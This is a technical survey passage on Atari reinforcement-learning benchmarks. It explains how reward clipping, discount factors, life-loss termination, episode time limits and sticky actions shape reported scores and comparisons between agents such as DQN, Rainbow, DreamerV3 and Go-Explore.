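DreamerV3 uses the same symlog formula as the simplest method above, but it does so to make numbers easier to predict and still adds up rewards in real points. For rewards and returns, the network spreads probabilities over a fixed row of values, spaced by symexp so that they are dense near zero and reach about 485 million in either direction. The prediction is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. In training, the algorithm splits each target between the two nearest values in the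 row. If these were 100 and 200, a target of 130 would put 70% on 100 and 30% on 200. The size of the correction depends only on the probabilities, so a reward of a million causes no larger a correction than a reward of one. Since the network learns how likely each outcome is, it can also value the gamble from the previous example at its true average of 112.5.

DreamerV3 also divides its returns by the spread between their 5th and 95th percentiles, unless that spread is below 1. This keeps the score's influence in proportion to that of a small bonus the agent gets for varying its actions. Hafner and colleagues removed their techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that each helped on average, but made a difference only on some tasks.

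For the numbers in Ms. Pac-Man, the compressions compare as follows:

| Points | Clipped | Symlog | Square root (ε = 0.01) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.42 |
| 200 | 1 | 5.30 | 15.18 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 7.38 | 55.01 |

### When rewards grow during a game

Most of these methods deal with differences in reward size between games. Dann and Thangarajah studied rewards that grow steeply within a single game, as in Video Pinball, where a bonus multiplier rises until the player loses the ball. They built two extreme tests. Ponglantis starts as Pong and, once the agent has scored 10 points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Exponential Pong multiplies each reward by 2ⁿ, where n is the agent's current score.

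In Ponglantis, Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase, probably because the first large rewards raised σ so much that the learning signal from Pong became too weak. Without playing Pong well, the agent could not get back to Atlantis. The square-root method made some progress. In Exponential Pong, both methods essentially failed. Clipping would turn that game back into ordinary Pong, which DQN plays well. Pop-Art's difficulty learning from small rewards alongside large ones may also partly explain why it did so much worse than clipping in Video Pinball.

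Dann and Thangarajah's own solution, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into parts of at most 1, which stand for successively larger amounts. If those amounts are 1, 2, 4 and so on, a reward of 6.5 fills the first two parts completely and 87.5% of the third, since 1 + 2 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5. The network learns a separate value for each part, and the algorithm multiplies each value by the amount its part stands for and adds up the results. Spectral DQN made considerable progress in both artificial games. In six ordinary Atari games, it comfortably beat both Pop-Art and the square-root method in three and lost to one of them in one.

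### The case for clipping

Schaul and colleagues trained the same agent on 57 games for a billion frames with clipping, Pop-Art, a square-root transformation, return-based scaling or no rescaling. Surprisingly, clipping had the best overall results, with a clear lead in the mean score. The researchers ran each game only once, so differences in single games could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the overall lead.

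Their explanation is that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the way many Atari games are built. This seems plausible, because a player who scores often is usually still alive and hitting things, and small, steady rewards are easier to learn from than rare, large ones. It also agrees with the Time Pilot result. In Schaul and colleagues' training runs, agents pursuing clipped rewards could reach higher real scores than agents pursuing the actual points, both in Alien and in Ms. Pac-Man, the standard example against clipping. Ghost hunting earned more in the Pop-Art experiment, but that may not hold for a different agent.

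Toromanoff and colleagues suggest that clipping may also explain why agents in Kangaroo collect easy points on the first level and never try to reach the second. The Pop-Art experiment gives little support to this, because restoring the real points only raised the Kangaroo score from 12,992 to 13,150. The agent's failure to explore is probably the larger problem.

Van Hasselt and colleagues accept that clipping is a good heuristic for Atari, but object that it brings knowledge about Atari into a method that researchers present as general. This objection is serious for anyone using ALE to measure general competency, because part of a clipped agent's score comes from how well the heuristic happens to suit the games. It matters less to someone who only wants to compare two learning algorithms under the same conditions.

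Clipping is still part of the usual Atari set-up for DQN and its descendants. Castro describes it that way in 2025, and his experiments use DQN and Rainbow, which clip rewards in their standard form. Agents that learn a model of the game mostly handle reward scale differently. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as representative of these agents and lists its symlog targets among the choices that keep training stable. A results table that compares DreamerV3 with Rainbow therefore covers agents trained on different rewards as well as with different algorithms.

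### Training with a discount, reporting without one

Even an agent that trains on unclipped points usually maximizes something other than the published score, because only the training discounts later rewards. A common rule of thumb takes 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps an agent looks ahead. At 15 actions a second, the settings in use work out as follows:

| Discount factor | Steps ahead | Seconds | Weight of a point one minute away |
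|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 100 | 7 | 0.0001 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 67 | 0.41 |

Pohlen and colleagues describe 0.99 as the usual choice and use 0.999 themselves, while DreamerV3 uses 0.997. Atari episodes can last half an hour.

In the earlier River Raid example, a discount factor of 0.99 reduced the 600 points from refuelling to about 6, so the agent preferred the 80 points for shooting the fuel container. With a discount factor of 0.999 and no change to the game or the agent's skill, refuelling was worth about 360 points and became the better choice.

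Training without a discount is difficult because the sum of rewards may never end, and because learning becomes less stable as γ approaches 1. Pohlen and colleagues explain that the values of neighbouring situations become nearly equal, so a correction to one easily changes the next as well. Since the next situation's value is part of the target for the first, the error can compound. They added a penalty for corrections that change the estimate for the following situation. Without it, their agent learned faster at first, but its performance later collapsed.

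Castro thinks the mismatch may even be desirable, since an undiscounted total gives agents with different discount factors a common test. That is fair for ranking agents, but it is misleading to treat a low score as a failure to learn, because the agent may have learned its discounted task very well. Castro asks authors to state the discount factors they use for both training and evaluation. For ALE, the evaluation discount factor is normally 1.

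The agent of Schaul and colleagues learns which discount factor to use in each game and whether to clip rewards. It has ten heads, which combine five discount factors, from 0 to 1, with clipped and unclipped rewards. Before each episode, a selection procedure picks the head that seems most likely to earn the highest undiscounted total in unclipped points. Clipping and discounting are therefore only ways of finding good play, which is still judged by the full score.

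## Deciding when an episode ends: lost lives and time limits

A final score also depends on when the game stops. In the first ALE benchmark, every episode ran until the game was over, which in most games means until the player had lost the last life. Mnih and colleagues trained the 2015 version of DQN on episodes that ended as soon as the agent lost a life, but tested it on whole games. Two years later, Machado and colleagues found both rules in common use. Experimenters usually also set a maximum episode length, because a strong agent can keep some games going indefinitely, and a game of Tennis never ends if the agent doesn't serve.

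Machado and colleagues note that an agent often has trouble learning the significance of a lost life when episodes end only at the end of the game, because a death usually doesn't reduce the score. Ending the episode at every death is an attempt to fix this.

### What a death costs the agent

A single formula for the Q-learning target covers both ordinary steps and the last step of an episode:

r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, a′)

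Here d is 1 if the episode ended at this step and 0 otherwise. Under game-over termination, d is 1 only when the game ends. Under life-loss termination, d is 1 at every death, so everything after a death counts as zero.

An agent that stays alive might expect 10 more points, all collected well before its next death. If it dies now, it loses a moment while the game puts it back, and can then expect 9. Both figures include discounting. Dying therefore lowers its expected return by 1 point. Setting d to 1 removes the 9 points from the target, so the agent learns that dying loses it 10 points.

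Ending the episode when a life is lost makes the agent too careful. A detour with a 30% risk of death is worth taking if it brings more than 0.3 extra points, but an agent trained this way will take it only for more than 3.

The error is not this large in every game. Let A be the points the agent expects before its next death, B the points it expects after that death, and W the points it could expect if it died right now, all discounted to the present. Then

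true cost = A + B − W

learned cost = A

and the two agree whenever B equals W. Some invented cases show the range:

| Situation | A | B | W | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The next death is far off | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Three identical lives, no discounting | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| The agent is on its last life | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dying is a shortcut | 5 | 0 | 8 | −3 | 5 |

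Life-loss termination does no harm if every life starts in the same situation. An agent that gets the most points out of each life then also gets the most out of the game, and it has a shorter problem to learn. Problems arise when something carries over between lives. An agent that picks up a key before dying may start its next life better off, but the value it learns for dying ignores this. In the shortcut case, the agent would gain by dying but cannot learn this, because its targets include nothing from after the death.

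Exaggerating the penalty for death can still raise the final score, because discounting makes the loss from dying look too small. Suppose an agent earns 10 points a second, has a minute left in its current life, and is out of action for two seconds after a death. With 15 actions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted value of carrying on is about 67 points. Dying first reduces this to about 49, so under game-over termination a death lowers the agent's discounted return by about 17 points, although it lowers the final score by 600. The agent would therefore give up a life for 50 points, and its published score would suffer. Under life-loss termination, a death lowers the discounted return by about 67 points, which is still far below 600 but enough to make the agent refuse the trade.

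Life-loss termination can also encourage an agent to die. Losing a life sets the value of what follows to zero, which is better than playing on if the agent expects to lose points. An untrained agent in Pitfall runs into many more penalties than rewards, so it could learn to prefer dying early.

### Resetting the game or only marking the end

Researchers describe two different procedures as ending an episode when a life is lost. In the first, the software resets the whole game after each lost life. In the second, the game continues with the next life, and the software records the end of the episode only in the replay memory, the store of past experience from which DQN learns.

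Descriptions of the same agents differ on whether losing a life resets the game. Toromanoff and colleagues write that DQN and Rainbow end a training episode after the loss of the first life, which sounds like a reset. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) describes the DQN rule as adding artificial boundaries to the replay memory. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates resetting the game from marking the lost life while play continues. It calls the second procedure passing life information to the agent, and notes that it lets the agent experience later parts of the game.

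Both procedures set the value after a death to zero, so the formula above applies to both, but they differ in which parts of the game the agent practises. Suppose an agent has three lives, survives for about a minute on each, and reaches the second level after two minutes. If every death resets the game, the agent hardly ever sees the second level in training, yet it spends the last third of each test game there. The agent does practise the second level in training if the software only marks each death as the end of an episode and lets the game continue.

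Resetting the game after a lost life could still help an agent that needs more practice with the opening. But if a paper states only that "episodes end on life loss", readers can't tell whether the game was reset or continued with the next life, and they may have to check the code that runs after the end signal.

### Does ending at a lost life help?

Castro and colleagues compared ending episodes when a life is lost with ending them at game over in their paper introducing Dopamine, a software library for reinforcement-learning research. They averaged five runs for each setting. The choice could make a dramatic difference, although less so for DQN than for its successors. Ending episodes at a lost life improved scores in some of the simpler games, possibly because lives in simple games resemble one another, as in the second row of the table, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

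The evidence against ending episodes at a lost life starts with *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), which Machado and colleagues credit with the observation that the practice can make an agent play worse. According to Castro and colleagues, this is because the agent cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. The 2016 paper was about exploration, and its agents received a bonus for reaching screens they had rarely seen. Its best-known result came from Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent learned to visit 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Exaggerating the penalty for dying is probably a serious handicap in such a game, since every room is full of traps and an agent that avoids all risk will stay where it is.

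Machado and colleagues advise researchers to use only the game-over signal. They argue that the benefit of the lives signal is questionable and that researchers should use as little game-specific information as possible. Toromanoff and colleagues agree and call it unfair to compare agents that receive this information with agents that don't.

The objection that the lives signal is game-specific information is weaker than it looks. ALE also needs separate code for each game to read the score and detect the end of the game, and nobody proposes to withhold either from the agent. A person playing the game can also usually see how many lives are left. The better objection is that if one agent learns with the lives signal and another without it, the difference between their scores may have little to do with their algorithms.

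Later experiments support that argument. Castro trained DQN both ways in 2025, with five runs each, and found that the setting can have a large effect on scores. The effect differs from game to game, so this may not contradict the 2018 finding that DQN was less sensitive. Clark and colleagues tested the marking procedure with their agent BTR, which adds six more improvements to Rainbow. They ran it with and without life information on three games, and concluded that results from the two settings can't be validly compared. The three games show that readers need to account for the difference, though they are too few to show which setting is better in general.

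Toromanoff and colleagues provide a less direct measure. They retrained Rainbow with episodes ending at game over, all 18 joystick actions available, and the agent's previous action sometimes repeated at random, as Machado and colleagues recommend. On a scale where the human world record is 100%, Rainbow's median score was 2.61%, compared with 4.20% using the scores from the original Rainbow paper. That gap is nearly as large as the one between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Because all three settings changed together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the lives signal.

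### What the software does by default

Most experimenters use a library for this part of the program, and the library has a default. Castro found in 2025 that life-loss termination was off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Gymnasium provides a common interface to many test problems, including ALE, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 are collections of ready-made learning algorithms. So two people who both train "DQN with default settings" may give their agents different targets after every lost life. Defaults can change with any new version, so setting the option explicitly and reporting it is safer than only naming the library.

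Toromanoff and colleagues point out that many games freeze after a lost life until the player presses a particular button, usually Fire. An agent whose episodes end only at game over has to learn to press it after each lost life. According to Castro, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 press Fire by default after a reset. If the software also treats a lost life as the end of an episode, the reset that follows can press the button for the agent. Some of the benefit that researchers see from life-loss termination may therefore come from the automatic button press rather than from the agent learning the value of a life.

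The rule for ending episodes can also change how much training an agent gets. The first ALE benchmark trained every agent for a fixed number of episodes. Machado and colleagues object that better agents survive longer in many games, so they got more practice per episode and could extend their lead. Ending episodes at each death would also have sharply reduced training under this method. Most researchers now measure training in frames, which avoids the problem.

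### Dying on purpose in Montezuma's Revenge

The version of Go-Explore that learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge is a real example of the shortcut case in the table. Ecoffet and colleagues had this version's agent return to promising places by playing, whereas the original version loads a saved emulator state. The algorithm keeps a list of places it has visited and the best route it knows to each. A new route replaces the old one if it scores higher or is shorter. The agent trains by following one of these routes, and earns an extra reward of 1 for each waypoint and 3 for the last one.

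This arrangement doesn't penalize deaths, so the agent could use them as shortcuts, which was sensible in a game that gives the player several lives. Agents have also died deliberately in Q*bert and Road Runner.

The agent's habit of sacrificing lives became a problem only because of a bug in ALE's version of the game, which left the agent stuck in the treasure room if it got there on its last life. Ecoffet and colleagues ended episodes at the first death for this version of the method and this game only. Sacrificing a life then ends the run and brings no advantage, and the agent never reaches the treasure room on its last life.

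They argue that ending the episode at the first death avoids the bug without making the game easier. That seems right, since the agent has only one life, while a normal player may use several. Their table of settings lists the first death as the end of the episode for this version, so its average of 97,728 points appears to come from games played on a single life. The rule also had a different purpose from DQN's. DQN's designers ended training episodes at a death so that the agent would learn to avoid dying, but still tested it on full games. In Go-Explore, the rule removed a tactic that is allowed in the original game but penalized in ALE's faulty copy.

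### How long may a game last?

ALE's designers added the time limit for the few games that might otherwise never end, but it applies to every game, and researchers have chosen very different values. At the console's 60 frames per second, they compare as follows:

| Used by | Frames | Playing time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machado and colleagues | 18,000 | 5 minutes |
| Rainbow, and ALE's default in 2025 | 108,000 | 30 minutes |
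| OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium | 400,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 21,600,000 | 100 hours |

In Atlantis and Enduro, good agents never die, so their scores grow roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that the same agent will score six times as many points with a 30-minute cap as with a 5-minute one.

A cap can also hide differences between agents. Toromanoff and colleagues observe that Rainbow, Ape-X and IQN, all descendants of DQN, have almost identical published scores in games such as Atlantis and Video Pinball. All three play until time runs out, and the small differences between their scores are due to chance. As agents improve, they reach the cap in more games, and the benchmark stops distinguishing between them in the games they play best.

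The length of the cap can even decide which agent wins. Imagine one agent that earns 1,000 points a minute but always dies after 20 minutes, and another that earns 600 a minute and never dies:

| Cap | Fast agent | Safe agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 minutes | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| 100 hours | 20,000 | 3,600,000 |

The time limit changes the task, because a short limit rewards quick scoring and a long one rewards survival. Neither is obviously the right test of skill.

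To measure the effect on real agents, Toromanoff and colleagues recorded what Rainbow had scored after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and without a limit. They did the same for Rainbow-IQN, their own combination of Rainbow with IQN. The percentages again use the human world record as 100%, and the last column counts the games in which the agent beat the record:

| Agent | Cap | Median | Mean | Records beaten |
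|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rainbow | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Rainbow | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow | None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN | None | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Rainbow-IQN is ahead of Rainbow when both have the same time limit, but Rainbow with 30 minutes has the same median as Rainbow-IQN with 5 minutes, and Rainbow without a limit is slightly ahead of Rainbow-IQN with 30 minutes. A reader comparing results from papers with different limits could therefore miss the improvement entirely. The mean rises much faster than the median as the limit increases, because a few nearly endless games contribute enormous scores. It would rise even more if Toromanoff and colleagues had not capped the score for each endless game at 200% of the record when calculating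 the mean.

Removing the cap also revealed a difference in skill in Asteroids, where Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five training runs and Rainbow did so in none.

### An impossible score in Atlantis

The highest published score that Toromanoff and colleagues found for Atlantis was 2,311,815, from the 2017 paper that introduced the learning algorithm PPO. They consider it almost certainly wrong because an agent could not earn that many points in 30 minutes, which would require about 77,000 points a minute. They add that the C51 paper, which introduced one of the components of Rainbow, contained the same mistake and was later corrected.

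A longer time limit would explain the PPO score. The algorithm came from OpenAI, whose Gym software allowed 400,000 frames by default, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. Reaching the PPO score in that time requires only about 21,000 points a minute, and a half-hour game at that pace would end with about 624,000. If this is what happened, the agent did earn its points, and the mistake was to put them in a table next to scores from half-hour games.

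Go-Explore's record-beating average of 1.7 million points in Montezuma's Revenge depends on the same limit. Ecoffet and colleagues say that Gym's cap of 400,000 frames, not the agents' ability, held the score down. When they removed the cap, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of play. At the same average pace, a 30-minute cap would have limited the agents to about 470,000 points, which is below the record.

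Toromanoff and colleagues also point out that the human records took several hours of play, so comparing them with an agent stopped after half an hour favors the human. Lifting the cap for the agent makes the comparison fairer in this respect, but it also gives the agent an advantage because it does not get tired.

### Limiting the time without reward

Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that researchers should not cap episode length in training or testing. When they removed the cap, BattleZone consistently reached a state in which the agent's actions had no effect, and Yars' Revenge did so less often. In that state, 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. The researchers attribute this to a bug in the emulator. One such freeze can ruin a training run, because the agent spends the rest of it in a frozen game.

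One solution is to end an episode once the agent has gone 5 minutes, or 18,000 frames, without any reward. An agent that keeps scoring can play on for up to 100 hours, which in practice amounts to no limit. The rule ends frozen games, games that the agent never started, and games of Tennis in which nobody serves, though it gives the agent no reason to serve.

This is a clear improvement on a fixed cap for games like Atlantis, but it has drawbacks. One 100-hour episode uses 21.6 million frames, and the usual training budget is 200 million, so an agent that never dies can finish at most nine episodes. Toromanoff and colleagues also recommend reporting the average of 100 consecutive training episodes, which would take more than 2 billion frames if the agent played every episode to the limit.

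The rule also counts only points as progress, so an agent that explores a maze for five minutes without scoring triggers it, but one that collects the same small bonus every four minutes never does. This could matter in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where rewards are rare and agents have to search for them. In these games, the policy-based version of Go-Explore instead ends an episode during exploration if it has discovered no new place for 1,000 steps, or a little over a minute. The agent can then continue without scoring as long as it keeps finding new places, but someone has to define what counts as a new place. For these experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues used knowledge of the particular game to do so.

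A time limit can also distort the learning target. When the limit stops a game, the agent is still alive and could have gone on scoring. If the program sets d to 1 there, as it would for a death, the agent learns that an ordinary situation is worth nothing, although it may have earned many points from an almost identical screen ten minutes earlier. The agent usually can't see the clock, so it can't tell the two situations apart. The program can avoid this mistake by leaving d at 0 when time runs out and using the estimated value of the next situation as usual. With a 30-minute cap and a discount factor of 0.99, the mistake would mainly affect the last few seconds of each episode. It becomes more serious with shorter caps and discount factors closer to 1.

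## Adding randomness so that memorized play does not score

In the original ALE, every episode of a game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same screens and the same score. An agent can earn a high score by repeating a sequence that worked before, without looking at the screen. Researchers call this fixed sequence an open-loop policy. Most people assume that an agent with a high score is following a closed-loop policy, which chooses actions according to what is happening in the game.

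### Why the games never vary

Atari games seemed unpredictable to players, although the console had no source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how programmers achieved this. Many games ran a pseudorandom number generator that always started from the same value. It advanced once per frame, even during the title screen, so its value when play began depended on how long the player took to start. Other games used the player's actions as a source of randomness.

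A program doesn't hesitate at the title screen, so this source of variety disappears in ALE. According to Machado and colleagues, resetting the emulator can also introduce variety through different timer values or memory contents, but ALE contains code that guarantees a single starting state.

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had designed to exploit it. It works as follows:

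1. The Brute stores all the games it has played as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action together with the screen and reward that followed. A point in the tree stands for the whole history leading up to it.
2. After each episode, it goes back along the path it has just played, from the last action to the first, and updates the value of every action on it.
3. In the next episode, it replays the best path it has found so far, with an occasional random action. If a random action leads to a higher final score, the new path becomes the best one. Random actions become rarer at points the Brute has visited often.

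In a deterministic game, the update in the second step is

q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b)

where h is the history so far, r is the reward for action a, h′ is the history after that action, and the maximum runs over the next actions b. An action that the Brute has never tried counts as minus infinity, so only a random choice can lead to it. Because nothing varies, trying an action once is enough to know its result for certain. The tree records screens as well as actions, but in a deterministic game the actions already determine the screens, so the Brute never has to interpret a picture.

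Suppose the first game ends with 200 points. In the second, a random action after 30 seconds leads to a total of 260. The third game repeats the second, apart from any new random actions. Machado and colleagues explain that this crude search works because single actions have little effect in most Atari games, so staying close to a promising sequence of actions helps.

They compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, a simpler learning method that uses hand-designed information about the relative positions of colored shapes on the screen. Each agent played five games for 50 million frames, and its score was the average of its last 100 episodes. The researchers then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, which make the console repeat the previous action with a probability of 25% at each frame:

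| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute won easily in Asterix and Space Invaders and lost in the other three games. Machado and colleagues add that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games in an earlier comparison that used a different test procedure.

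Sticky actions reduced the Brute's scores to roughly the level of random play. Clark and colleagues list random scores of 210 in Asterix, 68 in Seaquest and 148 in Space Invaders, and the Brute's score in Space Invaders was also 148. Someone who saw only the first column for Asterix would have judged the Brute the best of the three players, although it could do almost nothing when a game departed from the ones it had stored.

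Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is a fair conclusion for DQN, whose largest loss was 11%, but Sarsa lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Sarsa's losses don't necessarily mean it had memorized anything, because delayed actions also make a game somewhat harder.

### Memorizing with a neural network

The Brute is an extreme case, but ordinary agents can come to depend on determinism too. Hausknecht and Stone tested two neural-network agents produced by an evolutionary method, which improves networks through random variation and selection. One had evolved in deterministic games, and the other in the same games with 0.5% of its actions chosen at random. The first agent scored higher in deterministic games.

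The researchers then looked for a kind of randomness that would hurt the first agent and spare the second. They tried three, each on 61 games:

- A random wait of up to 499 frames at the start changed the first agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. It also did considerable damage to the second agent.
- Random actions drastically lowered the first agent's scores, even at a rate of 0.5%.
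- Repeating the previous action at random was just as damaging to the first agent and had very little effect on the second.

They preferred the third option. The evidence comes from a single pair of agents, but the results for the Brute, DQN and Sarsa are consistent with it.

### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues proposed this third kind of randomness as the standard for ALE. At every frame, the console executes the agent's chosen action with probability 1 − ς and otherwise repeats the action it executed on the previous frame. They set ς to 0.25.

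Suppose the agent switches from left to right. For the new action to take effect after exactly k repeats of the old one, the console must repeat "left" k times, with a probability of 0.25 each time, and then accept "right," with a probability of 0.75. The probability is therefore

0.25ᵏ × 0.75

Machado and colleagues print this formula with the two probabilities swapped. As printed, a new action would take effect immediately only 25% of the time, which contradicts their definition.

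Most agents choose an action every four frames. The console applies the rule at each of the four, and once it has accepted the new action, any further repeats are repeats of that action. A change of action then works out as follows:

| Repeats of the old action | Frames of the new action | Probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.69% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.17% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39% |

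On average, the new action is in effect for 3.67 of its four frames. It never takes effect in one of every 256 cases, or about once every 17 seconds for an agent that changes its action at every opportunity.

These small delays add up quickly for an agent that plays from memory. The probability that 20 consecutive changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and an agent can make 20 changes in under 1.5 seconds. Many of the delays will be harmless, but a memorized sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game, while an agent that watches the screen can correct for the delays.

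Sticky actions also change what counts as good play. If the agent orders a jump on the last safe frame, the jump comes too late 25% of the time. Ordering it one frame earlier reduces the risk to 6.25%, and two frames earlier to 1.6%. In a deterministic game this margin is unnecessary and may lower the score.

Hausknecht and Stone note that random repeats cannot affect a policy that always chooses the same action. An agent that never serves in Tennis will therefore still finish with zero points.

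### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had tried several methods before Machado and colleagues proposed a standard, and some are still in use:

| Method | What varies | What an agent can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | The number of idle frames before play | A deterministic game after the start |
| Human starts | The starting point, taken from a person's game | A deterministic game after the start |
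| Random action noise | Some actions, which the software replaces with arbitrary ones | Instant reactions on all other frames |
| Random frame skips | How long each action lasts | Instant reactions, since every action starts on time |
| Sticky actions | When a new action takes effect | A single repeated action, or tactics that tolerate short delays |

No-op starts came from the 2015 version of DQN, and Castro reports that its maximum of 30 no-ops is still the default in most software. That allows at most 31 different openings. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect.

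Machado and colleagues write that methods like the Brute still perform well with no-op starts, whereas Hausknecht and Stone found that random waiting disrupted their memorizing agent. The results probably differ because of how the agents were trained. Hausknecht and Stone's agent evolved with one opening and then encountered others, but a Brute that trains with random starts can build a separate branch for each.

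Human starts put the agent in more varied situations, but someone has to choose them, and the scores depend on the choice. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent cannot earn 21 points in Pong if it starts halfway through the match.

Random action noise stops memorized play but can also greatly reduce a skilled agent's score. Clark and colleagues tested their agent BTR in Phoenix, where the player has to dodge many projectiles. It scored about 330,000 normally, 194,000 with 1% random actions and 94,000 with 3%. BTR had trained with sticky actions, so the drop is more likely due to its need for precise control than to memorization.

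Sticky actions are gentler because they only repeat an action the agent recently chose, and the agent can still switch to another. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and dies by jumping off it. An agent can release the joystick before landing, and the console will probably register this in time. With a fixed random delay, the old action would continue until the delay ended.

Random frame skips are the closest alternative, but they prevent the agent from responding to anything that happens while an action lasts. The time between choices also varies, so the same discount factor covers a different amount of game time at each step.

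### Bugs that need exact timing

Some score exploits, including one in Q\*bert, require a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Random starts do not prevent them, because the agent controls every frame once the game is under way and can perform the sequence without error when it reaches the right situation.

Sticky actions make such a sequence unreliable, but they have less effect on exploits that need less precise timing. If the sequence needs ten changes of action, each on an exact frame, it succeeds with a probability of 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. An agent may still attempt it if the reward is large and the penalty for failure is small. An exploit that needs only one exact button press works 75% of the time with sticky actions, and one that allows a few frames of slack is almost as reliable as it would be without them.

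### Go-Explore and training in a deterministic game

Go-Explore started a dispute over whether an agent may train in a deterministic game if researchers then test it in one with added randomness. Its original version, which explores by loading saved emulator states, produces recordings of button presses much like the Brute's best path.

Ecoffet and colleagues then use these recordings to train a neural network with sticky actions. The network first practises from a point near the end of a recording. As it learns to match the recorded play, its starting point moves back towards the beginning of the game. The researchers also test the finished agent with sticky actions.

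Machado and colleagues recommend using sticky actions during training as well as testing, and reporting the scores that agents earn while learning. The case against this procedure is that Go-Explore's exploration phase does neither. Go-Explore can return to a distant room by loading a saved state, while other agents have to play their way there and may die on the way. A method that depends on exact repetition may also be useless where nothing repeats exactly.

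Ecoffet and colleagues reply that researchers already train most agents, including those meant for robots, in simulators, and that any simulator can save and restore its state. In their view, training can use determinism to find good behavior as long as tests show that the final agent can manage without it.

Their results support the second part of this argument. They trained networks from recordings for 11 difficult games. Playing with sticky actions, the trained agents beat the average score of the exploration phase in seven games and equalled it in Freeway. They scored lower in Solaris, Venture and Gravitar, with the largest drop in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. The comparison somewhat favors the training phase, because each network could learn from ten recordings and follow the best. Still, the agents are clearly not replaying fixed sequences.

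The argument is weaker for the other 44 games. Ecoffet and colleagues report that exploration found superhuman scores in all 55 games they tried, but they trained networks to play with sticky actions only for the 11 difficult ones. They say that training networks for the rest would have been very expensive and that existing algorithms already play those games well. This is a reasonable defence of the exploration method, but the 44 scores come from action sequences in a deterministic game and do not show an ability to play.

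Ecoffet and colleagues apply a stricter standard to other researchers' results, leaving out work tested only with no-op starts. They note that Agent57 passed human level under mostly deterministic conditions. They report that no earlier algorithm had scored any points in Pitfall with sticky actions, although some had without them.

The best answer to the critics is the version of Go-Explore that returns to promising places by playing. It trained with sticky actions throughout and averaged 20,093 points in Pitfall, compared with 6,463 for the average human. The version that loads saved states averaged 102,571 with similar game-specific information. The training procedures also differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of the benefit of loading states, but it suggests the benefit is large.

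Testing with sticky actions shows whether the finished agent has merely memorized a game, but not whether the algorithm could have learned the game without a deterministic copy to practise on. Only the version that returns to earlier states by playing addresses that question, and Ecoffet and colleagues tested it on two games.

### What the software does by default

Sticky actions have been part of ALE since version 0.5.0, and the Farama Foundation lists them as on by default, with a probability of 25%. In practice, the setting depends on how an experimenter loads the game:

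| Way of loading a game | Chance of repeating the previous action |
|---|---:|
| ALE's basic interface | 25% |
| Gymnasium name of the form ALE/Breakout-v5 | 25% |
| Gymnasium name of the form BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 | 0% |
| ALE's vector environment | 0% |
| EnvPool | 0% |

Since version 0.11, ALE has registered only the two Gymnasium forms in the table. The NoFrameskip-v4 form, which the Farama Foundation calls the most popular, leaves sticky actions off. The vector environment, which runs many copies of a game at once, uses up to 30 no-ops at the start instead of sticky actions, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*. The documentation for EnvPool, another library for running many games in parallel, describes its sticky-action probability of zero as a way to get deterministic results.

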